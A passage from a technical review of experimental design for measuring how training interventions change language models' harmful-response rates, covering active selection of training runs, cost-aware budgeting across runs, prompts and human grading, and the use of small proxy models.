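A laboratory with enough hardware will want to train several models in parallel. The formula extends to a batch of candidates:

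r(batch) = cᵀ(V + N)⁻¹c.

Here c lists each candidate's covariance with the average effect, V is the posterior covariance matrix of the candidates' expected outcomes, and N is the covariance matrix of their noise. If two of the models would share a new pretraining run, their shared error is included in the off-diagonal entries of N.

Checking every possible batch quickly becomes infeasible, since 240 candidates give over six billion batches of five. Song and colleagues leave batches to future work. Gao and colleagues take the candidates with the highest individual scores, which is fast but can select near-duplicates. If context one came in two almost identical versions, say models with 7.0 and 7.1 billion parameters, both would rank above context two. With a noise variance of 0.05, adding the second version to a batch that already had the first would add about 0.019, while adding a run in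 context two instead would add 0.036.

A greedy batch avoids this. The analyst picks the best candidate, updates the variances as if that run had finished, and repeats until the batch is full. This update doesn't require the run's result, because the variance formula doesn't include outcomes. Gao and Sejdinovic use this method and cite a classic guarantee that if a run adds less when more runs are already in the batch, a greedy batch achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

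That condition of diminishing returns can fail for matched comparisons. Suppose a developer wants to measure the effect of an extra fine-tuning stage on one base model. The rate of harmful responses without the stage has a prior standard deviation of 10 points. The effect is independent of that rate and has a prior standard deviation of 5 points. Each run has noise of 2 points. Before any runs, the variance of the effect is 25.

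- An ordinary run alone reduces it by 0, because the result says nothing about the stage.
- A run with the stage alone reduces it by 4.8, because a high rate could come from either the stage or the base model.
- The two runs together reduce it by 19.0.

The ordinary run has no gain by itself, but a gain of 14.2 once its partner is in the batch. If some other run had a gain of 6, a greedy method would choose that first, and with enough such options it might never start the pair. Listing the pair as one candidate that counts as two runs fixes this by giving it a gain of 9.5 per run.

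### Allowing for cost

When runs differ in cost, a natural score is the gain per unit of cost, r(z)/cost(z). Suppose that in the example a run costs three units in context one and one unit in context two, and the noise variance is 0.25. The first run would score 0.648/3 = 0.216 in context one and 0.288 in context two, so the developer starts with context two. After that, another run in context two would gain only 0.032 per unit, against 0.138 for context one, so the developer makes the second run in context one. Even if runs in context two revealed the outcome there exactly, the average effect would still have a variance of 0.48.

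This score can fail badly when the budget covers only a few runs. With exactly three units, the developer would use one on context two and have too few left for a run in context one. Using the other two units on context two as well would bring the total reduction to 0.332, about half of the 0.648 from a single run in context one. With so few runs, comparing complete plans using the batch formula is better.

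### When should results change the plan?

The calculations for the two-context example didn't use the results of any run, so if the kernel and noise variance are fixed, an analyst can compute the whole sequence of runs before training the first model. The results will change the estimate of the effect but not the choice of runs.

Cha and Lee consider this an advantage. They argue that choosing units and treatments based on past outcomes can make the treatment and the potential outcomes dependent. Their method therefore chooses experiments using preset values (a length scale and noise variance of 1, on rescaled features) and estimates the kernel from the data only when fitting the final model. The concern is weaker if the analysis uses a surrogate fitted to every recorded run instead of a plain comparison of the two arms.

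Preset values may be wrong. In the example, a developer who assumes a noise variance of 0.25 repeats context one, but context two would be the better choice if the true variance were 0.05. Adapting helps when the developer has to learn such settings from the runs. If the first few replicates are almost identical, the estimate of σ² falls and the rule chooses new contexts. If one arm is noisier than the other, it should get more runs, as in Neyman allocation.

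A good design depends on settings that can only be estimated from data, which Gramacy describes as a chicken-or-egg problem. The usual solution is to spread the starting runs over the design space and re-estimate the settings after each new run. In Gramacy's demonstration, which has two input features and starts from 12 points, the estimates usually change most in the early steps. Later updates can be less frequent, so a laboratory could wait for each result at first and train in larger batches afterwards.

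Early estimates can also lead to poor choices of later runs. Some sets of 12 starting points miss the region where the function varies most, and the fitted model then attributes nearly all variation to noise. Its uncertainty is highest at the edges, so the next points go there. The function is almost flat at the edges, so the new results seem to confirm the poor fit. Gramacy's remedies include a larger starting set and an upper limit on the length scale. Averaging the variance over a region, instead of picking the single most uncertain point, also helps.

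Starting runs that are all far apart bias the estimated length scale upwards, because they contain no information about how quickly outcomes change over short distances. A laboratory should therefore include a few similar configurations among its first runs, and some exact repeats to estimate the noise. Some rules choose runs purely to learn the length scale, but Gramacy finds that they produce clumps of similar runs and often poor predictions. Using such a rule first and a variance rule afterwards may be a reasonable compromise.

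With some surrogates, the results affect the variance directly. On the logit scale, a configuration's noise in percentage points depends on its rate of harmful responses, which is unknown until a run finishes. With causal forests, the analyst must estimate c(z) and v(z) from draws of the fitted model, much as Gao and colleagues do for their own criteria. Across draws, the covariance between the average effect and a candidate's expected outcome gives c(z), and the variance of that expected outcome gives v(z). Using these estimates in the formula for r(z) assumes that the draws are approximately normal.

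All the rules so far look only one run or one batch ahead. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual loop as short-sighted and computationally demanding. Theirs is one of several methods that train a neural network in advance on simulated experiments. The network learns to choose the next experiment from the results so far, and its training rewards information gained over a whole series of experiments. Their version also accepts prior beliefs and data from earlier experiments. If this information is wrong, the choices can be worse than without it, so a second component compares each piece with the results so far and discards any that seem inconsistent.

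The speed of such a policy hardly matters for training runs, because scoring a few hundred candidates takes seconds and a pretraining run can take weeks. Its ability to plan several steps ahead could matter more. For instance, it could choose an ordinary run because a later partner run will make it useful. But the policy can only be as good as the simulated experiments it was trained on, and simulating safety outcomes realistically would require much of the knowledge that developers are running the experiments to get.

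### Training new models or evaluating existing ones

An experimenter's options depend on who controls the runs. In the main version of ACE, the experimenter chooses both the context and the intervention and makes the run. Song and colleagues also cover two cases in which the experimenter has fewer options, both of which have counterparts in a large laboratory.

In one case, other teams decide which models to train, and the experimenter decides only whether each gets the filter. The experimenter then calculates r(z) for that context with and without the filter and picks the larger. In the other case, the experimenter chooses which team's run to include in the study, but the team decides whether to filter. The score is then an expected reduction,

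e(x) r(x, 1) + (1 − e(x)) r(x, 0),

where e(x) is the probability that the team will apply the filter. In the two-context example, ordinary runs are worth nothing because the laboratory already knows the unfiltered outcomes. If the team working in context one would filter with a probability of 0.3, its run is worth 0.3 × 0.648 = 0.19. A run in context two with a probability of 0.9 is worth 0.9 × 0.288 = 0.26, so it becomes the better choice.

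In ActiveCQ and Causal-EPIG, the only choice is whose outcome to measure. A laboratory faces the same choice if it has an archive of trained models that nobody has tested for safety. The formula for r(z) still applies, but the candidates are now the configurations in the archive, and careful selection saves tests rather than training runs. An automatic test takes little compute compared with pretraining, so the laboratory could test every model. Careful selection is worthwhile when testing is expensive, for example when specialists have to read long transcripts.

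An archive limits how precise the estimate can become, however carefully the laboratory selects from it. Gao and Sejdinovic use the term "irreducible uncertainty" for the variance that would remain after measuring everything in the pool. If all the filtered models in the archive came from context two, measuring them perfectly would still leave a variance of 0.48 out of the original 0.84, and the laboratory would have to train a filtered model in context one to reduce it further. If the archived filtered models all came from context one, only 0.03 would remain.

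A developer could rank logged models and new runs on one list by gain per unit of cost. Logged models would usually come first because they cost so little to test. But r(z) measures only variance, so a logged model scores the same as a newly assigned run of the same configuration, even if unrecorded confounders bias the logged outcomes. One safeguard is to include in the surrogate an uncertain offset shared by all logged outcomes. Testing more logged models cannot average out this offset, so their scores fall.

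## How accurate have active methods been in tests?

Researchers can measure an estimate's accuracy only if they know the true effect, so most tests of active methods use simulated outcomes. Active methods clearly beat random choice when results contained almost no noise, or when the target population differed from the available units. Otherwise, the advantage was often small or absent. No published study seems to have used these methods to choose training runs and then checked the estimated effect on a safety outcome.

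### Simulations with two features

Song and colleagues tested ACE on simulated units with two numerical features. Each experiment used 100 units, with a pool of 500 to choose from, and was repeated 50 times. They compared ACE with random choice and with the simpler rule of picking the outcome with the most uncertain surrogate prediction. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated average effect, multiplied by 1,000.

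| What the experimenter chooses | Random choice | Most uncertain outcome | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit and treatment | 7.42 | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| Treatment only, for units that arrive unchosen | 7.42 | 4.75 | 5.65 |
| Unit only, with a treatment that others decided | 45.80 | 49.92 | 32.92 |

In the first row, ACE cuts the error by 85%, but the simpler rule achieves 97% of that reduction. The simpler rule mainly spreads the units over the range of features, and ignores the target population and the difference between the arms. Spreading the units evenly helps because random choice leaves gaps and makes the two arms differ by chance. Cha and Lee prove that their rule, which minimises variance averaged over all contexts, also minimises the imbalance between the treated and untreated groups.

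In the second row, the experimenter can't choose where to place the units, so the gains shrink to 36% for the simpler rule and 24% for ACE. The gap between the two could be due to chance. With 50 repetitions, each figure has a standard error of about 10% of its value, so neither this gap nor the one in the first row is much larger than its standard error.

Targeting the effect clearly helps only in the third row, where ACE's error is about a third lower than the simpler rule's, a gap of roughly three standard errors. The simpler rule does no better there than random choice. The third row is also by far the hardest case, and even ACE's error there is more than four times that of random choice in the first row.

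### What realistic noise would do to the gain

Song and colleagues do not state how much noise they added, but their results imply an upper limit. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in one result. With 50 units in each arm, noise alone gives the estimated effect a standard error of σ√(2/50), or 0.2σ, even if the experimenter knew how outcomes vary with the features and had to estimate only the overall level in each arm. An error of 0.00111 therefore implies that σ was below about 0.006, for outcomes that range from roughly 0 to 1.

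If the outcomes were rates of harmful responses, the noise would be at most 0.6 percentage points per run. The true effect would be about 6 points (assuming evenly distributed features), and the errors in the first row would be 0.74 points for random choice and 0.11 for ACE. In the 150-model experiment, single models trained with the same recipe had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With that much noise and 50 runs per arm, the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.68 points, however well the experimenter chooses the runs.

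The next table adds this noise to the simulated errors by summing the variances. The last row also shrinks the differences between contexts, because real recipes differ much less than the simulated outcomes, which cover almost the whole scale. Twenty-five recipes with a standard deviation of 3.5 points would typically span about 14 points.

| Assumptions | Error with random choice (points) | Error with ACE (points) | Reduction |
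|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 0.74 | 0.11 | 85% |
| Noise of 3.4 points, outcomes spanning 100 points | 1.01 | 0.69 | 32% |
| Noise of 3.4 points, outcomes spanning 14 points | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1% |

These figures are rough because noise also makes the surrogate's predictions worse, possibly more so when the runs are badly spread. But the 85% reduction requires more precision than pretraining experiments have. When noise dominates, almost any balanced set of runs from the target population does about equally well.

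### When the target differs from the pool

Gao and Sejdinovic varied the target population in their tests of ActiveCQ. They used the same kind of surrogate, a Gaussian process, with every rule and repeated each test 20 times. The rules selected only whose outcomes to measure, and the scores measure error in each arm's mean, not directly in the difference between the arms.

In the main simulation, the uncertainty-based rules had similar errors when the target was the whole population, and all of them beat random choice. But no rule consistently beat random choice at estimating the plain average on data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a trial whose records researchers often use for such tests. The data set has 747 units with 25 real features, but only 139 units received the treatment, and the outcomes are simulated. Gao and Sejdinovic attribute the result to the close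 match between pool and target, and to having too few observations for so many features, which makes the surrogate's uncertainty estimates poor. A laboratory's archive, with many recorded settings and few filtered models, looks more like IHDP than like a simulation with two features.

On IHDP, the targeted rules did poorly for subgroup outcomes under one fixed treatment. Gao and Sejdinovic attribute this to the imbalance between the arms and to the separate surrogates, whose kernel shares no information between arms.

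Targeting helped most when the target population differed from the pool. In one simulation, the main feature ran from −2 to 2 in the pool but only from −1 to 1 in the target, and the other features had similarly narrow target ranges. The targeted rules clearly had the lowest errors in that simulation and in a shifted version of IHDP. The Lalonde data, from a study of a job-training programme, cover 2,675 people, 151 of whom received the training. The table shows the mean squared error for a shifted target, again with simulated outcomes.

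| Rule for choosing whose outcome to measure | 20 outcomes | 60 outcomes | 100 outcomes | 200 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.6 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 11.0 |
| Reduce total variance over the pool | 22.6 | 19.7 | 14.7 | 11.9 |
| Cover the pool evenly | 22.6 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| Learn most about the surrogate's parameters | 22.6 | 16.0 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Reduce variance for the target (ActiveCQ) | 22.6 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

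The targeted rule had a lower error with 60 outcomes than random choice had with 200. Reducing variance over the wrong population was worse than choosing at random. The targeted rule's advantage over the best rival was largest early on and had almost disappeared by 200 outcomes. The table shows squared errors, so the fall from 16.1 to 9.1 at 60 outcomes means the typical error was about 25% lower.

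Targeting can still improve accuracy when results are noisy, unlike spreading runs evenly. Suppose that only a tenth of an archive's runs belong to the target population and that the rest provide no information about it. A random sample of 100 runs then contains about five relevant runs per arm, and with noise of 3.4 points per run, the estimated effect has a standard error of 2.2 points. If all 100 runs come from the target population, the standard error is 0.68 points.

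A developer can get much of that benefit without an active method, by sampling at random from the target population. Gao and Sejdinovic's random baseline draws evenly from the pool, so their results don't show how much their rules would improve on a random sample weighted towards the target. Their analysis assumes the pool covers every kind of unit in the target. An archive of small models doesn't meet this condition if the developer wants to estimate the effect on models larger than any in it.

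In their tests of batches of 5 to 25 runs started together, smaller batches gave lower errors because the surrogate was refitted more often. Building each batch greedily was the most reliable approach, but taking the highest-scoring candidates usually did almost as well.

### A bound on the variance

Gao and Sejdinovic also prove a bound on the uncertainty that remains after n measurements:

Var(τ) ≤ η² + C γₙ/√n.

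Here τ is the quantity being estimated, η² is the pool's irreducible uncertainty, and C is a constant. γₙ is the most information that any n measurements from the pool could give about τ. The variance falls towards the lowest level the pool allows if γₙ grows more slowly than √n.

The proof requires diminishing returns, which can fail for matched comparisons between arms. It also has a gap, because the theorem defines γₙ as information about τ but the proof uses information about the whole outcome function. Gao and Sejdinovic leave the connection between the two to future work.

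Even if the bound holds, it doesn't show that active choice beats random choice. If γₙ stops growing, halving the second term takes four times as many measurements, whereas doubling the number of runs in a randomised experiment halves the variance of a plain difference between the arms. The constant can also be enormous. In the proof it grows with the size of the pool and the similarity of its units, and it is infinite if two units have identical features. This would happen in an archive containing two runs that differ only in their seed, unless the analyst merged them.

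The bound limits the variance that the surrogate reports, which measures actual error only if the surrogate's assumptions are right. Refitting the surrogate after each batch changes the scale of this variance, so Gao and Sejdinovic compare rules by checking the estimates against the true values instead.

### The best rule depends on the surrogate and the data

Gao and colleagues tested the two versions of Causal-EPIG with three main surrogates: Bayesian causal forests, Alaa and van der Schaar's multi-task Gaussian process, and a Gaussian process whose smoothness can vary. They used three simulated data sets and two with real features, IHDP and the HIV drug trial ACTG-175, and ran each test ten times.

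Gao and colleagues expected the τ criterion (for the effect) to suit causal forests and the μ criterion (for both potential outcomes) to suit Gaussian processes, but the results only partly supported this. In the main simulations, the τ criterion was the best or among the best with all three surrogates, including both Gaussian processes. The μ criterion also beat most of the alternatives but did somewhat worse with causal forests. They suspect this is because a forest predicts a treated outcome by adding its estimates of the baseline and the effect, which combines their errors. On IHDP and ACTG-175, where the effect is harder to detect, both criteria were near the top and the μ criterion did especially well. On IHDP, rules based on each unit's probability of treatment were also competitive, probably because that data set has strong selection bias.

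A developer therefore can't pick a rule from the type of surrogate alone. These tests also score the estimated effects by their root mean square error across contexts. A rule can do better on that score without estimating the average effect any better, because errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged.

### Evidence from model training

The tests apply best to experiments in which a developer assigns the intervention, can choose among many contexts and can afford around 100 runs, as with cheap fine-tuning. ACE's simulation has the same structure, and numerical features such as model size or the share of code in the data can replace its two features. The basic reason for targeting also applies, since runs in heavily weighted contexts are more useful for estimating the average whether the units are patients or models.

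Several other features do not carry over:

- **Noise.** ACE's simulation had almost none. In the simulation that Gao and Sejdinovic used for most of their robustness checks, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, while the largest term in the outcome had one of 2.3. In the 150-model experiment, noise and the differences between recipes were about equal.
- **Shared errors.** The surrogates in ActiveCQ treat every result's error as independent, which is wrong for models fine-tuned from the same base model.
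- **Cost.** The tests count units or outcomes as if each cost the same, but a large pretraining run can cost thousands of times as much as a small one.
- **Range.** The shifted targets lay within the range of the pool, whereas developers often want to know about models at or beyond the edge of what they have trained.

Researchers could test active methods directly without training new models. They could take a finished set of randomised runs, hide the results, and have an active method choose which result to reveal next. They would then compare the method's estimate with the one from the full set. The 512 small models that Tang and colleagues trained on random data mixtures would suit this test, although that study measured task performance, not safety.

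Random choice can be a strong baseline in a related task, selecting preference data, which are the comparisons between responses that developers use in fine-tuning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and training makes the preferred one more likely. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an active rule that chose prompts on which the model was uncertain and then pairs of responses that it rated very differently. The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the main results average three seeds.

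Oh and colleagues measured success by the share of prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. In tests of harmlessness with three models and four judges, active and random selection each had the higher average in six of the 12 combinations. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection scored higher for all three models, in one case by 85% to 66%. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds when selection was active and 9 seconds when it was random.

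Active selection helped when training was fragile. With one safety judge, random selection lowered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points across seeds. With active selection, accuracy barely changed and the standard deviation was 0.4 points, so the benefit came from avoiding occasional collapses.

This rule chose examples to train on, not runs for measuring an effect. Its extra computing time would be trivial compared with that of a pretraining run. Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection did well because the model's own responses were already close to what the training needed. Similarly, in the ActiveCQ tests, there was little to gain from careful selection when the pool already resembled the target.

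## How should a budget be divided among large runs, small runs, repeats and test responses?

When results are noisy, choosing contexts carefully helps little, and the precision of an estimate depends more on how the developer divides the budget. Extra test responses, seeds, configurations and larger models each reduce a different part of the error. A test response may cost a fraction of a cent, while a pretraining run can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

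### Responses per run

Suppose a run costs C and a response costs c, including its grading. Runs of the same configuration differ with variance σ_b², and a single response has variance σ_w². For a harmful-or-not label with rate p, σ_w² is about p(1 − p). With n runs and R responses from each, the mean has variance (σ_b² + σ_w²/R)/n, and the experiment costs n(C + cR). A budget of B therefore pays for n = B/(C + cR) runs, and the variance becomes

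(σ_b² + σ_w²/R)(C + cR)/B.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on R. One, σ_b²cR, grows with R because money spent on responses is not available for runs. The other, σ_w²C/R, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

R = √[(C/c) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)].

Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, give the same formula for the best number of patients in a therapy group, with the group in place of the run. *Optimal Sample Size Calculation in Cost-Effectiveness Longitudinal Cluster Randomized Trials* (2026) substitutes the budget in the same way and gets a similar square-root formula for a more complicated trial.

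Suppose a fine-tuning run costs $200, a response costs $0.002, 20% of responses are harmful, and the harmful rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The cost ratio is 100,000 and the variance ratio is 0.16/0.0025 = 64. The best number of responses per run, R, is the square root of their product, about 2,530, which adds about $5 to the cost of each run. The table shows how much more other choices of R would cost for the same precision.

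| Responses per run | Testing cost per run | Extra budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.20 | 56% |
| 1,000 | $2 | 2% |
| 2,530 | $5 | 0% |
| 10,000 | $20 | 5% |
| 50,000 | $100 | 43% |

Any number of responses from about 1,000 to 10,000 is nearly as good as the optimum. This wide range helps because σ_b is hard to estimate from a few runs. Candel and van Breukelen handle such uncertainty by designing for the worst plausible values. If σ_b could be anywhere from 2 to 8 points, the worst case is 8, which calls for about 1,580 responses. If the true value is 2, that choice would cost 13% more than the best one.

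Because of the square root, R also grows slowly as runs get more expensive. At $35,000 per run, the price that *Alignment Pretraining* implies for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the best R is about 33,500 responses, which cost $67.

The same formula gives the best number of fine-tuning seeds per pretraining run. In the 150-model experiment, pretraining took about 745 GPU-hours and accounted for 32% of the variance, while fine-tuning took about 30 GPU-hours and accounted for 19%. The best number of seeds is therefore √(745/30 × 0.19/0.32), or about four. Extra seeds remove little of the noise, but they take so little compute that using four per base model instead of one would reduce the compute needed for a given precision in a recipe's mean by about 20%.

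### Prompts that every run shares

The derivation assumes that each response has an independent error, as it would if every run got its own random sample of prompts. But developers normally give all runs the same prompts. This helps because a prompt that most models fail on raises the harmful rate in both arms, so its effect largely cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports how large a difference between two models must be to be significant at the 5% level on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. If each model solves about half the problems and an analyst compares only their totals, the difference must reach 11 percentage points. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

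An intervention may also work better on some prompts than on others, however, and that variation does not cancel. Let σ_d be the standard deviation of the effect across prompts, P the number of prompts and n the number of runs per arm. Even with unlimited responses to each prompt, the estimated effect has a variance of at least

σ_d²/P + 2σ_b²/n.

More runs shrink only the second term. If σ_d is 20 points and the test has 100 prompts, the first term alone gives a standard error of 2 points. The experiment could then never have more than about a 71% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points, however many models the developer trained. With σ_b at 5 points and 16 runs per arm, the total standard error is 2.7 points. Quadrupling the runs would lower it to 2.2, while using 1,000 prompts instead would lower it to 1.9 at a tiny fraction of the cost.

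The best number of prompts therefore grows with the budget. With one response per prompt, the earlier formula still works if σ_w² is replaced by σ_w² + (B/C)σ_d²/4. In the invented example, the best number for a budget of $6,400 would be about 4,400 prompts instead of 2,530.

When good prompts are plentiful, it is best to collect one response per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for a fixed total of T responses, with M responses to each prompt. The variance is (M × V_between + V_within)/T, where V_between and V_within are the variances between and within prompts, so it is smallest at M = 1. The derivation ignores the work of obtaining new prompts. Wang recommends averaging over repeated answers because an existing benchmark has a fixed number of questions. In addition, when two models are compared on the same questions,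 the noise from answers is usually larger than the noise from questions. A developer can follow both recommendations by using every suitable prompt once before repeating any.

A developer who wants to know about harmful requests in general needs to count σ_d²/P as error, but one who cares only about a particular test can ignore it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, makes a similar distinction for the rating models. The choice of raters is a source of error for a researcher who wants to generalise to other competent models, but much less so for one who will always use the same few.

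### When people have to grade the responses

If a specialist has to read every response at $1 each, the best number of responses per run in the invented example falls from 2,530 to 113. The experiment then costs 2.3 times as much for the same precision, so choosing carefully which responses to grade is worthwhile.

Active testing does this. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, wanted to estimate a model's average loss on a large pool of unlabelled items while paying for only a few labels. Their method has four steps:

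1. Show a cheap language model a few labelled examples and have it predict the label of every item in the pool.
2. Score each item by the loss that these predictions imply for the model under test. The score is high where the two models disagree.
3. Draw items at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, and get the true labels.
4. Average the losses with weights that correct for drawing some items more often than others.

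The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the cheap model predicts badly. Poor predictions make it less precise.

In Berrada and colleagues' tests on four text-classification tasks, including sentiment and hate speech, active testing lowered squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, so random sampling would need roughly 50% more labels to match it. A model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one with 70 billion. The method did badly on one data set, which had many wrong labels. Of the 45 items on which the large model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled, and removing such items solved the problem. Mislabelled items tend to look surprising, so a method that favours surprising items will select many of them. The same problem arises in safety grading if the graders are careless or the guidelines are vague.

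Active testing is more valuable when grading takes up more of the budget. In the invented example, reducing the response variance by 32% would cut the total cost by about 12% if specialists grade the responses at $1 each, but by less than 1% if grading is automatic and costs $0.002 per response.

Another approach is to have an automatic judge grade everything and a person check a random sample. The estimate is the judge's average plus a correction for the errors found in the sample. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of responses to check:

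π = √[(c_judge/c_person) × MSE/(V − MSE)].

V is the variance of the person's labels, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the judge's labels and the person's. If the judge is wrong on 5% of responses and the other figures are as before, a person should check about 3% of responses. Grading would then cost roughly a third as much as reaching the same precision with human grading alone. If the judge's errors are mostly in certain kinds of response, the developer can save more by checking those more often.

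Under this formula, the judge doesn't help when its MSE exceeds V. In the 150-model experiment, human labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%, so the first judge must have been wrong on at least 25% of responses. Its MSE was therefore at least 0.25, while V was about 0.20. A developer with such a judge would have to recalibrate it first, for example by replacing each label with the probability that a person would agree with it.

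A developer can also choose which prompts get more responses. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tests a rule for making this choice when estimating how many prompts produce a behaviour with a probability above some threshold. On three benchmarks, the rule had sampled every prompt at least once by the time it had used an average of two responses per prompt. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it needed an average of four. Until a prompt is sampled, its estimate comes entirely from the prior.

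### Repeating a configuration or trying a new one

There is a similar choice between repeating a run to measure a known configuration more precisely and running a new configuration to extend coverage. In *Replication or exploration?*, Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017) worked out when each is better for a Gaussian process whose noise varies across the input space. They wanted accurate predictions everywhere, but their argument also applies to estimating an average effect.

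A new configuration z would reduce the variance of the average effect by c(z)²/(v(z) + σ²(z)), where the noise σ²(z) may now differ between configurations. Let g be the reduction from the best available repeat. Repeating is at least as good as exploring if, for every new configuration,

σ²(z) ≥ c(z)²/g − v(z).

The condition is easiest to meet when the new configurations are noisy or give little information about the target, but it can hold even when a new configuration has no noise. In the two-context example with a noise variance of 0.25, the right-hand side is zero for context two at the second step, so repeating context one would be no worse even if a run in context two measured its outcome without noise.

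Looking only one run ahead undervalues some new configurations because it ignores the option of repeating them later. Binois and colleagues therefore compare sequences of several future runs. Each sequence tries one new configuration, at a different point in the sequence, and uses the other runs for repeats. If the best sequence starts with the new configuration, the experimenter runs it now, and otherwise repeats an existing one.

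In a demonstration with one input and 500 runs, one of the two most accurate versions used 60 distinct settings and repeated some up to 30 times. In another test with 200 runs and noise about as large as the signal, choosing runs sequentially gave the most accurate predictions when the surrogate model could estimate where the noise was high. When the surrogate assumed constant noise, choosing runs sequentially was not significantly better than using an even grid.

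Few laboratories can afford hundreds of runs. A few dozen cannot show in detail how noise varies, but they might show that one arm is noisier than the other. Binois and colleagues describe a rule for dividing repeats among fixed configurations, in which each configuration's share is proportional to the standard deviation of its noise times a measure of how much it matters for prediction. If unfiltered runs had a standard deviation of 6 points and filtered runs 2 points, and both mattered equally, a developer with 40 runs would make 30 unfiltered and 10 filtered. The difference between the two arms' means would then have a variance of 1.6, compared with 2.0 for an equal split.

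Exact repeats are often interchangeable with near-repeats, such as models with 1.0 and 1.1 billion parameters. In an epidemic simulation, Binois and colleagues found that replacing tight clusters of settings with exact repeats hardly changed the accuracy of predictions. Exact repeats also measure the noise, so some are worth including even when new configurations score slightly better under the formula.

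### What small models reveal about large ones

Proxy models, which are smaller or more briefly trained models that stand in for the large one, could save the most of the budget. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten data sets, and checked on six tests whether data that gave small models a low loss did the same for the largest models.

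The losses of small proxy models usually correlated strongly with those of the largest models. This was true of proxies with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest models. The smallest proxies, which had 19 times fewer parameters than the largest models and used 370 times less compute, still correlated strongly on four tests but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. Proxies could be informative even when they answered no better than chance, because their loss still varied with the training data.

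A high correlation does not show that an effect is the same size at both scales. If every filter's effect were five times as large in small models as in large ones, the correlation would still be perfect. Correlation is enough for choosing the best data set, but measuring an average effect also requires the slope of the relationship between small-model and large-model results. The ten data sets were also very different, and some came from a single source such as Wikipedia. Agreement on such different data sets is weaker evidence that the two scales would agree on two versions of the same filter.

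Even the ranking can depend on how the developer trains the proxies. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public data set and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. The original did better at one learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. Using the same settings for both data sets favours whichever one those settings suit. Developers of large models normally tune the settings to the data.

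The proposed remedy is to train proxies at a very low learning rate, ten to a hundred times below the usual one. For a single update with learning rate η, the change in test loss is approximately

−η × (alignment) + ½η² × (curvature term).

Alignment measures whether the update that reduces the training loss also reduces the test loss. The curvature term can reverse the ranking of two data sets when the learning rate η is large, but is negligible when η is small. Wang, Wu and their co-workers tested this on 23 data recipes. Their target models had up to 1 billion parameters, and they tuned the settings of these models separately for each recipe. The rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy at low rates.

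In a causal study, the learning rate is part of the context in which an effect is measured. A filter's effect at a fixed learning rate is a different quantity from its effect when developers retune after filtering, and developers who will retune need the retuned effect. Training at a very low learning rate helps rank recipes by that effect but gives little information about its size. It may also leave a model too poorly trained for a meaningful test of refusals.

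### One surrogate for several scales

Instead of trusting or dismissing small models as a group, a developer can include size in the surrogate. Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixture Optimization*, use a Gaussian process with the kernel

k = k_mixture × k_size × k_steps.

As with any product kernel, a small run shifts the prediction for a large run on a similar mixture, and has a smaller effect the more the two runs differ in size.

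The team pretrained 472 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters on random mixtures of five data sources. They first used these runs to check how well results carry over between sizes. A small neural network trained on half of the 1-billion-parameter runs explained 75% of the variance in the other half's loss on Wikipedia text. Adding the 700-million-parameter runs raised this to 96%, and also adding all the smaller runs left it about the same, at 94%. For the same total compute, 32 runs of 85 steps explained 82% of the variance, compared with 69% for 16 runs of 196 steps.

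Yen and colleagues tested the Gaussian process by letting it choose runs one at a time by expected improvement per unit of cost, a rule for finding the best mixture. Training a new model at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a neural network fitted to the 472 runs to predict the results. The method found good mixtures 2.6 to 3.3 times as fast as two alternatives that trained only at the target size. The network's predictions lack the noise of real runs, which probably makes the method look better than it is. A developer who wants to measure an average effect could keep the kernel, but would need to choose runs by variance reduction per unit of cost instead.

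A product kernel has trouble when the scales are only weakly related or the relationship changes across the design space, as Lu, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) note in *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*. The alternative they prefer models the difference between scales explicitly:

f_large(z) = ρ f_small(z) + δ(z).

Here ρ is the slope between the scales, and δ is a separate Gaussian process for the part of the large-model result that the small models don't predict. Small runs can nearly eliminate uncertainty about f_small, but they provide no information about δ.

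### One large run or several small ones

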